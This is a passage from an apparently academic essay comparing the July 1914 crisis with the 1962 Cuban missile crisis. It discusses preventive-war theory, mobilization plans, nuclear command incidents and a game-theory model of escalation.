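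Other evidence counts against a deliberate preventive war. The political scientist Joseph Nye writes in *1914 Revisited?* (Project Syndicate, 2014) that key members of the German elite did not believe in one. Schroeder adds in his chapter that Germany and Austria-Hungary had passed up several earlier opportunities for war when their chances were better. In the early hours of 30 July, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg urged Vienna to accept mediation and warned that Germany would not let its ally draw it "wantonly into a world conflagration," which he had no obvious reason to write if he wanted a continental war.

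Copeland thinks Bethmann Hollweg was only pretending to seek peace, so that he could say afterwards that he had done everything possible to preserve it. Trachtenberg thinks the change of tone was sincere but attributes it to the news that Russia was about to mobilize against Austria-Hungary. Levy compared the telegrams and their timing. When Bethmann Hollweg first mentioned the Russian mobilization to Vienna, he described it as "far from meaning war." His tone changed sharply only after a warning from Grey arrived from London, and he then stopped writing about how to put the blame on Russia. Levy's explanation is more convincing, because a chancellor who was pretending would have had every reason to keep blaming Russia. The fear of decline made German leaders willing to gamble on a war, but most of the civilians seem to have hoped for a smaller war than the one that followed.

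### One theory for both crises

Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) bases a general theory of major war on the fear of decline. In this theory, the risk of war depends on a state's strength relative to its rivals and on how it expects that to change. A state that leads now but expects to fall far behind has the strongest reason to start a major war.

Germany in 1914 matches this description closely. According to Copeland's account, as summarized in Thompson's chapter in Goertz and Levy, German leaders thought they had the strongest army in Europe but expected to lose that position to Russia by 1916 or 1917. They decided in 1912 that only a preventive war could stop the decline, then put it off to strengthen the navy against Britain. The theory therefore predicts that Germany would start a war in 1914, whoever governed it.

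In 1962 the United States was the state with the lead. Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962* gives these figures, drawn from works by Raymond Garthoff and Robert McNamara:

| Strategic forces, 1962 | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 156 | 44 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 144 | 97 |
| Long-range bombers | 1,300 | 155 |
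| Nuclear warheads | over 6,000 | about 300 |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* gives a different count, of about 3,500 American nuclear weapons at the height of the crisis. Norris (2012) complains in *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle* that most accounts mention some types of weapon and leave out others. The American lead was very large on any of these counts.

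The missiles in Cuba would have narrowed the American nuclear lead. Portland State University estimates that they doubled the Soviet missile force and in theory allowed a Soviet first strike to destroy 80 to 85 per cent of American strategic weapons. Even then, at least 900 of the 6,000 American warheads would have survived, three times the entire Soviet stock. Copeland calls a short-term loss of this kind, caused by a rival's arms or alliances, a "power oscillation". Knowt's study notes on his book, *Dale Copeland, Origins of Major War*, list the missile crisis among the Cold War crises that raised the chance of a major war. The theory therefore predicts a dangerous confrontation in 1962, but not necessarily a war.

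This gives a structural answer to the puzzle, because the two situations differed in a way that did not depend on who the leaders were. A settlement could undo the United States' loss in 1962 by removing the missiles from Cuba, whereas no settlement that Russia would have accepted in July 1914 could have stopped it from growing stronger.

This is a convincing explanation of why the missile crisis was easier to settle, but a weaker one of why nobody attacked. An air strike might also have removed the missiles, and the wish to prevent a loss of power was a reason to strike before more of them were ready. The United States also had a long-term motive like Germany's, since Soviet missile production would sooner or later reduce its enormous lead, but Kennedy did not act on it. Copeland's theory gives a structural reason why war was more likely in 1914 than in 1962, which is a form of the weak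 claim. To support the strong claim, it would also have to show that the situation in 1962 ruled out an attack.

### What nuclear weapons changed

Nuclear weapons are the most serious confounder in the comparison, because they were present only in the crisis that ended peacefully. In a Project Syndicate column, Nye compares them to a crystal ball that shows leaders what their world would look like after a war. He suggests that the three emperors of 1914 might have been more prudent if they could have seen their empires destroyed and their thrones lost by 1918. He has no doubt that this crystal-ball effect strongly influenced the American and Soviet leaders in 1962.

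According to Levy's chapter, every German leader in 1914 regarded a war that included Britain as the worst possible outcome. But the generals expected a short war, in which British troops would arrive too late to save France. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could find similar reassurance about a nuclear war. In the earlier numerical example, attacking now was worthwhile if the chance of a later war was above 60 per cent. If the harm from any war rises from 20 to 150 and nothing else changes, that threshold rises to 89 per cent.

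A defender of the strong claim can use the crystal-ball effect to explain both outcomes. On this view, the pressures of 1914 led to war because nobody could see how ruinous it would be. By 1962 the ruin was plain to everyone, so the crisis ended in peace. Different leaders would not have changed either outcome, and the missile crisis would be evidence *for* the strong claim.

This reply fails because the same weapons left Kennedy free to take steps that could have led to a nuclear war. The Joint Chiefs knew as well as he did what nuclear weapons could do, and they still recommended an attack on Cuba. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number of Soviet warheads on the island at 158 by the time of the blockade, nearly 100 of them for short-range missiles. If the United States had invaded, Soviet troops would most likely have used the short-range weapons against the landing forces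 and the American naval base at Guantánamo. American analysts spotted launch vehicles for one type, the Luna, on 25 October. But according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, policymakers learned only in 1992 that the Lunas' nuclear warheads had already been in Cuba. The members of the ExComm could all picture a nuclear war, but they didn't know how directly an invasion might lead to one.

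Advisers may recommend bolder action than they would order if the decision were theirs, so it is possible that anyone in Kennedy's place would have grown cautious, though nobody can test this. The crystal-ball effect probably explains a good part of the difference between the two outcomes, but there is no good evidence that it made peace certain.

Nuclear weapons also caused some of the danger, since they were what the dispute was about.

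### How much room 1914 left

Even if nuclear weapons explain much of 1962, the strong claim could still hold for 1914. Levy tested this in a 1990–91 article, which he reworked for Goertz and Levy, by asking what each government wanted and could do at each stage. He distinguished four outcomes and worked out how each government ranked them: a negotiated peace with large but not unlimited Serbian concessions; a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia; a continental war that also involved Germany, Russia and France; and a world war that Britain joined as well.

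| State | Best outcome | Second | Third | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria-Hungary | local war | continental war | negotiated peace | world war |
| Germany | local war | continental war | negotiated peace | world war |
| Russia | negotiated peace | world war | continental war | local war |
| Serbia | negotiated peace | world war | continental war | local war |
| France | negotiated peace | local war | world war | continental war |
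| Britain | negotiated peace | local war | no clear order between continental and world war | no clear order between continental and world war |

All six governments preferred a negotiated peace to a world war. World war still broke out because the governments in the first two rows preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace, and because German leaders believed Britain would stay out at first. Bethmann Hollweg gave up that belief only on 29 July, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.

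The ranking is Levy's judgement and depends on disputed evidence, especially for Germany. The historian Fritz Fischer and his followers think German leaders wanted a continental war most of all, while those who regard the war as inadvertent think these leaders preferred a negotiated peace to such a war. Kennedy and Khrushchev both preferred a settlement to any war they could expect. If Levy is right, the governments that started the war of 1914 did not, and this difference has nothing directly to do with alliances.

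A late chance to avoid war came on 28 July, when Wilhelm II proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, stop there and let the other powers mediate. Bethmann Hollweg took twelve hours to send this "Halt in Belgrade" plan to Vienna, and weakened it first. Berchtold thought a temporary occupation would leave the Serbian army intact and only postpone the next crisis. Levy believes Germany could probably have forced him to accept, even on 30 July, by threatening to withdraw its support. Instead, Bethmann Hollweg dropped the plan that evening, after new reports of Russian and Belgian military preparations.

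Levy nevertheless treats such mistakes as secondary, because the conflicting interests and the limits on each government predated them. In a later summary, he adds that these constraints tightened as the crisis went on, leaving governments fewer ways to manage it without seriously harming their interests. Levy also warns that mistakes in July 1914 do not prove that mistakes caused the war, since leaders managed the 1962 missile crisis successfully despite many misperceptions, perhaps with some luck. To show that better management would have prevented the war, a researcher would need a case in which skilful leaders settled a crisis with equally incompatible aims and equally severe constraints, and October 1962 does not meet that standard.

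Schroeder argues that the war was unavoidable, and begins by explaining the peace that preceded it. Austria and Russia had been rivals since the eighteenth century, yet they had fought each other only in 1809 and 1812, when Napoleon dragged them into half-hearted campaigns. Schroeder attributes this peace to methods that the great powers had used many times. Acting together, they had forced small states to stop provoking large ones and had made large states hand their grievances over to the group. After Sarajevo, they could have taken up Austria-Hungary's complaint, investigated the murders themselves and imposed sanctions on Serbia, but for almost a month no government even considered doing so. Schroeder concludes that leaders could have prevented the war but found the necessary steps unthinkable, because they all assumed that each alliance now had to look after itself.

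Schroeder's argument relies heavily on the fact that nobody tried joint action, which is weak evidence that it was impossible. He says that the old methods still worked in a dispute over the Turkish Straits early in 1914, and Grey proposed a conference on 26 July. A safer conclusion is that joint action in time was very unlikely. Schroeder's explanation is also structural only in a broad sense, since it rests on assumptions that the governments shared and could in principle have given up.

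William Thompson puts more weight on how many rivalries were active at once. He counts 38 strategic rivalries worldwide in 1913, more than half of them involving a European state. He borrows the idea of a "system accident" from Charles Perrow, who studied disasters such as nuclear reactor failures. When the parts of a machine are closely connected, one failure can set off others that nobody foresaw. In 1914 Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia formed one cluster of rivals, and Germany, France, Britain and Russia formed another. The alliance between France and Russia joined the two, so a fight in the Balkans could quickly reach the English Channel.

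Thompson thinks so many rivalries had reached a dangerous stage that some incident was likely to set off a war, and he gives the murders in Sarajevo less importance than Lebow does. But he does not claim that the rivalries were enough to cause the war, and he admits that a single case cannot settle the question. His account highlights a difference from 1962, when one rivalry overshadowed all the others and its two parties could settle it themselves.

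Levy concludes that war was likely in July 1914 and became more likely each week, but that Germany could probably have stopped it as late as 30 July. This is a strong version of the weak structural claim, and it is the best supported of the three conclusions.

The table shows how similar the two crises were. Most of the differences made peace easier to keep in 1962, so the peaceful end of that crisis is weaker evidence against the strong claim than it first appears. Better evidence against the claim is that leaders in both crises had choices that could have changed the outcome.

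| Feature | July 1914 | October 1962 | Effect of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small state with a powerful protector | Serbia and Russia | Cuba and the Soviet Union | Shared |
| War plans and pressure of time | Present | Present | Shared in outline |
| Dependence on allies | Germany and France each thought they could not afford to lose their main ally | Neither superpower needed an ally to survive | Towards peace in 1962 |
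| Great powers involved | Five went to war | Two | Towards peace in 1962, with some risk of overreaction |
| Feared loss of power | Russian growth, which no likely settlement could stop | Missiles in Cuba, which a settlement could remove | Towards peace in 1962, though it was also a reason to strike early |
| Balance of strength | Two fairly even blocs | Large American lead | Unclear: a reason for Khrushchev to give way, but also for the United States to attack |
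| Nuclear weapons | None | On both sides | Strongly towards peace in 1962, though they also caused the crisis |
| View of a negotiated settlement | Vienna and Berlin preferred a continental war | Both leaders preferred it to war | Towards peace in 1962 |

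## Mobilization plans and military organizations

War plans and tight deadlines existed in both crises, but the armed forces carried out their plans only in 1914. An organizational explanation of war starts with what those forces had prepared and what they did without orders from top leaders.

The best-known study of this kind is *Essence of Decision* (1971), by the political scientist Graham Allison, which explains the missile crisis with three separate models. The rational-actor model treats a government as one person choosing the best means to an end, and the governmental-politics model explains policy by bargaining among officials. The organizational model starts from the premise that thousands of people can act together only if they have rehearsed what to do. Armed forces therefore keep a stock of prepared routines. In a crisis, leaders choose from that stock, and the organization carries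 out the chosen routine much as it has practised it, including details that nobody at the top has considered.

Soviet crews in Cuba, for example, laid out the missile sites in the same pattern as at home and at first did little to hide them, which helped American analysts recognize them. A single planner would hardly have shipped missiles across the Atlantic in secret and then left them in plain view. Allison also used the model to explain why the ExComm had so few options at first. The Chiefs rejected a small air strike because air force planners classed the missiles as mobile and would not promise to hit them all. Civilian analysts looked again in the second week and thought a small strike could work.

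Jack Levy applied the idea of organizational routines to the outbreak of wars in *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (1986), with July 1914 as his main illustration. A rigid plan is dangerous if leaders can only carry it out in full or do nothing. But officers may also refuse to prepare a smaller option because they think it would lose the war. In that case, the state's strategic situation explains the plan's rigidity, even though it looks like the result of routine.

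### The German plan

In 1914 Germany had only one up-to-date plan for a war against another great power. Alfred von Schlieffen, a former chief of the general staff, had devised it, and his successor, Moltke, had revised it. Most of the army would march through Belgium into France while a smaller force held off the Russians, who needed longer to mobilize. Once France had fallen, trains would carry the army east. Moltke told Conrad in May 1914 that he hoped to be finished with France about six weeks after operations began.

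The tightest deadline was for the attack on Liège, a fortress city in Belgium. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera explains in *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984) that the German advance depended on the city's railway junction, whose bridges and tunnels the Belgians could destroy. Moltke thought his troops could take the city only by surprise, before the Belgians had fortified the gaps between the forts. Units of the standing army therefore had to attack as soon as Germany mobilized, long before the reservists reached the front.

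Russia and Austria-Hungary could mobilize and then wait, but the German plan had no pause between mobilization and attack. The general staff kept the planned attack on Liège secret from Bethmann Hollweg and perhaps from the Kaiser.

### Russia's missing half-measure

On 28 July the Russian government announced that it would mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone. The generals then told the civilians that the army had no plan for a partial mobilization, which General Anton Denikin later called a "pure improvisation". The army had one railway schedule, and a partial call-up would throw that schedule into confusion. The chief of the general staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, told Sazonov that once a partial mobilization had begun, the army could not carry out a general one.

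The Russian generals may have exaggerated, so this case may fit Allison's model less well than it appears to. Van Evera thinks they probably left partial mobilization unprepared because they considered it dangerous. They expected Germany to join any war between Russia and Austria-Hungary, and a partial mobilization would have left the German frontier open. If they had prepared a plan for it, the civilians might have used it. The generals also remembered the Balkan crisis of 1912, when the Austro-Hungarian army mobilized near the Russian border without Russian intelligence noticing.

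The tsar approved general mobilization on 29 July and cancelled it the same evening, after a telegram from Wilhelm II. Only partial mobilization went ahead. The next afternoon Sazonov persuaded the tsar to approve general mobilization again, and Yanushkevich said that he would smash his telephone afterwards so that nobody could reach him with another cancellation. The order went out at six in the evening. Sazonov hoped to keep the mobilization secret, but the army called up its reservists with red notices in the streets, and the German ambassador arrived at the foreign ministry the next morning carrying one. Berlin had reliable confirmation by 11:45 a.m. and ordered preliminary measures at one o'clock.

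Even a workable partial mobilization might not have prevented war. German officials had let the Russians think that Germany would tolerate one, but on 29 July the German foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, told them that a partial mobilization would force Germany to mobilize too. Van Evera thinks Germany decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilization, before it knew of the general one. But Bethmann Hollweg's telegram to Vienna described the Russian measures as far from meaning war, which is hard to reconcile with Van Evera's view. German policy on this point was probably unsettled until 30 July, so a partial mobilization could have gained some time, but nobody can say how much.

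### The Kaiser and Moltke on 1 August

Late in the afternoon of 1 August, just after the Kaiser had ordered mobilization, a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London. It suggested that Britain might stay neutral, and keep France neutral too, if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser told Moltke to send the whole army east instead. Moltke refused, saying that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised" and that an army sent east without preparation would arrive as a disorganized mob with no supplies.

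Moltke was right that no current plan existed, because in 1913 his own staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern deployment. The railways might still have managed one. Barbara Tuchman, in *The Guns of August* (1962), tells how the head of the staff's railway division took Moltke's answer as an insult to his department and wrote a book after the war to show that he could have had four of the seven armies in the east by the middle of August.

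Kaiser Wilhelm let the trains continue west but ordered the troops about to enter Luxembourg to stop. An advance party had already crossed the border and had to come back. At about eleven that night a message from King George V showed that the offer had been a misunderstanding, and Wilhelm told Moltke to go ahead.

The German army obeyed Wilhelm's order to halt on the evening of 1 August 1914 for as long as he wanted it to, although people often cite that evening as proof that a timetable overruled a head of state. Wilhelm had no other deployment to put in place of the western one, and he had not asked for one in time. Turning the army east might have kept France and Britain out of the war, but it would not have kept the peace, because Germany declared war on Russia that same evening.

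### Did the plans cause the war?

Van Evera argues that the expectation of quick, decisive offensives lay behind all these plans, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger. He calls this mistaken belief the cult of the offensive. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, claimed to prove by arithmetic that faster guns help the attacker. He reasoned that if two thousand men attack one thousand and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire a thousand more bullets a minute than the defenders. At ten shots a minute each, the margin grows to ten thousand. Foch ignored that the defenders are behind cover while the attackers are running across open ground.

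If attackers usually win, a small head start can decide a war, so every army has a reason to mobilize first and in secret. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government that it would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day's delay. Van Evera calculates that the greatest lead anyone could have gained by mobilizing in secret was two to four days, because the other side usually noticed within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two. He concludes that the wish to move first caused the war only "in some modest measure". His larger claim is that leaders who understood the strength of defence would have wanted flexible plans for a single frontier, and that armies might then have mobilized and stayed in their own trenches.

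Some evidence suggests that the German generals were less confident than this account requires. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in his essay for Jervis and colleagues, draws on Stig Förster's research into the general staff. In 1905 Moltke predicted that a war against France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle" that would exhaust Germany even if it won. Internal studies found that the army could not achieve the plan's main goal of encircling and destroying the French army. At one point in the crisis, the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, thought Germany could start mobilizing two or three days after Russia and still finish first. Moltke may have kept the plan because he thought every alternative was worse, which would have given him a reason to attack even if he did not expect an easy victory.

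The historian A. J. P. Taylor gave the best-known version of the case against the plans when he remarked that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen. Holger Herwig, in *Military Doomsday Machine* (2011), calls this argument specious. Conrad had pressed for war year after year, and the civilians had refused each time. The generals in Berlin and St Petersburg also urged mobilization in July 1914, but according to Herwig they did not succeed until the politicians had decided on war. In each capital, at most about a dozen people made that decision, after weighing the alternatives.

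Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia supports Herwig. Conrad said his army could not attack in strength until about 12 August and saw no need to declare war before then, but Berchtold insisted on declaring it on 28 July. One German diplomat explained that the purpose was to forestall mediation. The civilians chose not to use the two more weeks that the military timetable left for diplomacy.

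Herwig's evidence shows that generals could not start a war by themselves, but it is weaker on how military plans shaped the war that politicians chose. The German leaders backed a war over Serbia, but their only plan for fighting Russia began with an attack on Belgium. In *The Illusion of Limited War* (1969), Konrad Jarausch argues that Bethmann Hollweg took a calculated risk on a local war in the Balkans, and that the gamble failed partly because Russia ordered general mobilization.

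The main dispute is over how much the leaders understood. Van Evera thinks the Russians mobilized without fully realizing that for Germany mobilization meant war, and that the British did not realize it either. Grey saw Russian mobilization as a reasonable precaution and did not try to stop it. In his 1990 article *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, Trachtenberg argued instead that leaders knew mobilization meant war when they ordered it. In his later essay, he makes a similar point about the preparatory measures Russia began on 26 July. The Russians tried to keep these measures secret, and he reasons that they would have acted openly if they had thought them harmless.

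Russia's secrecy about its preparations is good evidence that the Russians knew they were taking a risk, but not that they had chosen war. A government might hide its preparations to get a head start, or because it hopes peace will hold if its neighbour doesn't notice. According to Russian foreign ministry records, Sazonov wanted general mobilization kept quiet to avoid worsening relations with Germany.

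Trachtenberg is more convincing that Sazonov understood the danger of general mobilization than that he understood how quickly war would follow. Sazonov must have known that mobilizing could well lead to war with Germany. But he could not have known that a German mobilization would leave no time for talks, because the German plan to seize Liège in the first days of mobilization was secret.

Gavin thinks political rivalries, not railways, caused the war, although the hope of a short, decisive war made governments more willing to gamble. This order of importance seems right. The mobilization plans spread the war to the west and left less time for second thoughts, but they do not explain why Vienna and Berlin wanted a war with Serbia.

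### Alerts, submarines and spy planes in 1962

On 24 October 1962 the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and long-range missiles, moved to DEFCON 2, the last level of readiness before nuclear war. Its war plan was about as inflexible as Moltke's. The sociologist Andreas Glaeser writes in *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025) that Kennedy and McNamara had demanded more stages of escalation and a narrower choice of targets, but the military had resisted. The plan in force that autumn still used about 3,500 nuclear weapons, down from more than 4,000 in the previous one. Glaeser doubts that these changes meant much, because officers had trained for all-out war for years and could not unlearn it in a few months.

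The political scientist Scott Sagan searched the records of the American nuclear forces for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He wanted to know whether careful organizations can make dangerous technology safe through discipline and backup systems, or whether the system accidents that Charles Perrow described will sometimes happen whatever the operators do. Several incidents during the missile crisis support Perrow:

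- **25 October.** A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so the pilots of nuclear-armed fighters heard the signal to take off for war. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.
- **26 October.** A crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched a long-range missile on a test scheduled before the crisis. By then other missiles at the base had nuclear warheads.
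- **28 October.** Radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. Somebody had been running a training tape of such an attack when a satellite came into view. The staff discovered the mistake only after the predicted moment of impact had passed.

In each case somebody noticed the mistake or waited long enough for it to become obvious, so the incidents are also evidence that the safeguards worked. Sagan argues that the safeguards could also cause trouble. For example, the Duluth alarm was meant to protect the bombers and fighters, but it nearly sent some of them into the air.

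The two U-2 incidents of 27 October also began with routines. When Kennedy heard that one of the planes, flying from Alaska, had strayed over Soviet territory, he said, "There is always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word." Khrushchev complained the next day that his side could easily have mistaken the plane for a bomber. Glaeser thinks Kennedy's remark misses the point, because in any crisis some routine that is harmless in peacetime will cause trouble.

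The Soviet commander in Cuba had ordered his air defences not to fire without his explicit approval. He fell ill and nobody could reach him, so his deputies decided for themselves whether to fire. They had spent a sleepless night expecting an American invasion, and their training had taught them that bombers follow reconnaissance planes.

The American navy's pursuit of Soviet submarines went wrong in a different way, because the navy had to improvise. McNamara had forbidden live ammunition against Soviet vessels, and the navy had no way to send orders to a submerged submarine. It therefore decided to drop practice depth charges, which are weaker than real ones, as a signal to surface. The American government sent Moscow an explanation of the signals, but it probably never reached the submarines, which could hardly receive messages underwater.

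On the evening of 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine, B-59. It had been underwater for days, its batteries were nearly empty, and men were fainting from the heat. The captain had strict orders never to let anyone force him to the surface, and the crew thought they were under attack. According to men on board, an American plane opened fire with machine guns when the submarine came up. The captain ordered an emergency dive and told the crew to make its nuclear torpedo ready. The submarine group's chief of staff, who was on board, persuaded him not to use it. Parts of the crew's accounts are disputed, but there is no dispute that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

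A captain like this one had the ability to fire a nuclear weapon whether or not he had the authority. Glaeser points out that commanders often have to hand over the ability long before they mean to give permission, since a crew that can't fire without a call from headquarters is useless once communications fail. The Soviet navy had given the submarine captains this ability when they left port. Soviet crews on land could also fire without authority. On 27 October Moscow ordered its commander in Cuba not to use any nuclear weapon without permission, but the order might not have restrained the crews of the short-range weapons if the United States had bombed them for several days.

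Glaeser concludes that Kennedy and Khrushchev were both losing control of their forces in the field, while each believed the other was still in control of his, so accidents and local decisions looked deliberate. The incidents involving the two U-2s and B-59 support this well. He also cites a report that an American missile crew on Okinawa received a mistaken order to launch, which a sceptical officer questioned, but no document has yet confirmed the story. His argument that any army changes once it leaves its barracks for the field is plausible too, but it doesn't establish whether the change makes escalation more or less likely. Some local officers in 1962 made matters worse, but the man who calmed B-59's captain was also a local officer acting without instructions.

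### What was different in 1962

Armed forces pushed towards escalation in both crises, so war plans and routines alone cannot explain why only one crisis ended in war. Military organizations might still explain the difference if those of 1962 gave leaders something that those of 1914 did not. The table compares the main military steps.

| Step | Had the military prepared it? | Could the forces stop there? |
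| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian partial mobilization, 1914 | No | Yes, but at a cost to any later general mobilization |
| Russian general mobilization, 1914 | Yes | Yes |
| German mobilization, 1914 | Yes | No, because it began with an attack |
| American alert at DEFCON 2, 1962 | Yes | Yes |
| Blockade of Cuba, 1962 | In part; the navy improvised its signals to submarines | Yes |
| Air strike and invasion of Cuba, 1962 | Yes | Probably not after the first bombs |

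The blockade gave Kennedy an option between doing nothing and going to war, because it let him act without killing anyone. This was possible partly because Cuba is an island close to the United States, and the American navy was far stronger than the Soviet one in the Caribbean. No navy could have put pressure on landlocked Serbia in the same way. But the leaders of 1914 also had intermediate options, including a halt in Belgrade, and Berchtold didn't want one. The blockade mattered because Kennedy was looking for something short of an attack. A similar option could not have kept the peace in 1914 while Vienna and Berlin preferred war.

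The clearest organizational difference between the two crises was whether leaders could reverse a military step. Kennedy could relax the blockade one ship at a time, and on 25 October he let a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, sail through. He could also keep American bombers and missiles on alert for as long as he liked. Russia's mobilization did not have to end in an attack either. Russia and Austria-Hungary had both strengthened their forces in the winter of 1912–13 and later stood them down. Only the German plan joined mobilization to an invasion, because it depended on seizing Liège within days. If the German army had been able to mobilize and wait, diplomats would have had at least a few more days after 1 August, and Grey's warnings would have had longer to take effect in Berlin. But the Germans expected their advantage over Russia to shrink with every day of waiting, so they might not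 have waited long.

The public part of the crisis was longer in 1914 than in 1962. Nine days passed between the ultimatum to Serbia and Germany's declaration of war on Russia, compared with six between Kennedy's speech and Khrushchev's acceptance. The governments in Vienna and Berlin had also planned in secret for 18 days, from 5 to 23 July, so they were partly responsible for the lack of time.

In 1914 an army seemed to lose its head start with each day of talks, but in 1962 the Americans needed the time for their own preparations. According to Glaeser, the air force would be ready to start bombing about a week after Kennedy's speech, and an invasion by more than 90,000 troops could follow a week later. Kennedy could therefore give the blockade several days to work without delaying an attack.

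The blockade is also a limited explanation for why the crisis did not lead to war. Glaeser thinks that if Khrushchev had refused to give way, Kennedy would more likely than not have ordered an invasion, partly because of pressure from voters and Congress. The blockade postponed that decision, and Khrushchev settled before Kennedy had to make it.

Civilians watched the military more closely in 1962 than in 1914. Gavin is struck by how few institutions Europe had in 1914 for sharing information. He suggests that a body like the American National Security Council, where civilians and soldiers could compare plans, might have helped stop the crisis from escalating. Bethmann Hollweg had not heard of the attack that would open Germany's war, and the Russian government had announced a partial mobilization before Sazonov learned that there was no plan for one. In October 1962 Kennedy and McNamara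 questioned the Joint Chiefs about the number of sorties and the rules for stopping ships, and rejected their advice to attack.

This supervision worked best on decisions that reached the White House. It kept American planes from bombing the site that had shot down Major Anderson. It could not prevent unforeseen mistakes, such as the flight from Alaska. McNamara's ban on live ammunition did not stop the crew of the submarine B-59 from thinking they were under attack, and no one in Washington knew that the submarine had a nuclear torpedo.

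## Beliefs about the opponent: one game model applied to both crises

Russia's partial mobilization in 1914 and the American blockade in 1962 were both limited steps meant as warnings. Austria-Hungary carried on anyway, but Khrushchev began to look for a settlement. They may have responded differently because they expected different things to happen next. The political scientist Frank Zagare argues for this explanation in *Framing an Analytic Narrative* (2025), which applies one game theory model to the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, the July Crisis and the missile crisis.

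Zagare did not design the model for any of these crises. A researcher who builds a model around one event can adjust it until it fits, and inferring people's preferences from their choices comes close to circular reasoning. Levy, for instance, concluded that Vienna preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace, partly because it kept avoiding mediation. But Austro-Hungarian leaders would have avoided mediation just as firmly if they had expected Russia to stay out. Zagare therefore starts with general assumptions about what states want in a crisis and then checks whether the model fits what they did.

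### The Asymmetric Escalation Game

Zagare developed the model, the Asymmetric Escalation Game, with Marc Kilgour. It has two players, a Challenger who may try to change the existing situation and a Defender who would rather keep it. In 1914 the Challenger is Austria-Hungary, backed by Germany, and the Defender is Russia, backed by France. In 1962 the Soviet Union is the Challenger, because it sent the missiles, and the United States is the Defender. The players move in this order:

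1. The Challenger accepts the status quo, which ends the game, or makes a demand.
2. The Defender concedes, which also ends the game, or responds in kind, or escalates.
3. After a response in kind, the Challenger either stops or escalates. If the Defender has escalated, the Challenger either gives way or escalates too.
4. If the Challenger escalated after a response in kind, the Defender either gives way or escalates too.

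These moves can lead to six outcomes. In *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe* (2009), Zagare describes what each would have meant in July 1914.

| Outcome | How the players reach it | Meaning in July 1914 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status quo | The Challenger makes no demand | Austria-Hungary leaves Serbia alone |
| Defender concedes | The Defender does not resist the demand | A local war, with Russia standing aside |
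| Limited conflict | The Defender responds in kind and the Challenger stops | A negotiated settlement after Russia's partial mobilization |
| Challenger wins | The Challenger escalates and the Defender gives way | Russia stands down while Austria-Hungary defeats Serbia |
| Defender wins | The Defender escalates and the Challenger gives way | Austria-Hungary and Germany back off after a full Russian mobilization |
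| All-out conflict | Both escalate | A continental war |

Zagare and Kilgour assume that both players prefer winning to losing, and that each would rather win or lose at the lowest possible level of conflict. The Challenger therefore likes an immediate concession best, followed by the status quo, a win by escalation and a limited conflict. The Defender likes the status quo best, and a win by escalation second.

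The model leaves three preferences open because they determine which threats a player would carry out. A Challenger is *Hard* if it prefers all-out conflict to giving way when the Defender escalates, and *Soft* if it would rather give way. A Defender is *tactically Hard* if it prefers a limited conflict to conceding the demand. It is *strategically Hard* if it prefers all-out conflict to letting the Challenger win by escalating. A Defender can be Hard at both levels, one or neither.

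Each player knows its own type but has to guess the other's. If the Defender responds in kind, the Challenger learns that the Defender is tactically Hard, since a tactically Soft one would have conceded. The Challenger still does not know whether the Defender would go on to fight an all-out war.

### Three equilibria for three crises

Zagare looks for the game's perfect Bayesian equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each player's plan is the best available given its beliefs, and the players revise those beliefs by the rules of probability as they watch each other move. If the Challenger is probably Hard, there are six equilibria. Zagare discards one because it depends on implausible beliefs, and two more because the Challenger never makes a demand in them. He matches the remaining three to the crises.

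In the *No-Response Equilibrium*, which describes 1909, the Challenger always makes its demand and the Defender always concedes because it expects the Challenger to escalate if it resists. Russia, still weak from its war with Japan, was Soft at both levels.

The *Constrained Limited-Response Equilibrium* describes 1962. The Challenger makes a demand because it thinks the Defender will probably concede. If the Defender responds in kind, the Challenger is surprised and concludes that a Defender willing to resist at all is probably willing to fight an all-out war. It therefore stops escalating, and the conflict stays limited.

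The *Escalatory Limited-Response Equilibrium* describes 1914. The Challenger again expects a concession but meets a limited response. This time it concludes that the Defender will probably go no further, and it often escalates. If it is wrong, all-out war follows.

Two governments can draw opposite conclusions from the same response, as an invented example shows. Suppose both think there is an 80 per cent chance that the Defender will concede. The first government divides the other 20 per cent into 15 for a Defender that is Hard at both levels, and so ready for all-out war, and 5 for one that is only tactically Hard. The second divides it into 5 and 15. The Defender then responds in kind, which rules out the types that would have conceded. If both remaining types always respond in kind, the first government now puts the chance that the Defender is ready for all-out war at 75 per cent, and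 the second puts it at 25 per cent. Nobody could have seen this disagreement in their original forecasts of whether the Defender would concede, because those were identical.

Zagare thinks Berlin and Vienna disagreed in much this way at the end of July 1914.

### Vienna, Berlin and the partial mobilization

There is good evidence that German leaders at first expected Russia to stand aside. The Kaiser thought neither Russia nor France was prepared for war, and his chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, agreed. On 21 July Bethmann Hollweg told his ambassadors to warn the other powers that any intervention could have "inestimable consequences", which makes sense as an attempt to keep a war local. As late as 25 July, Jagow still thought nobody in London, Paris or St Petersburg wanted war.

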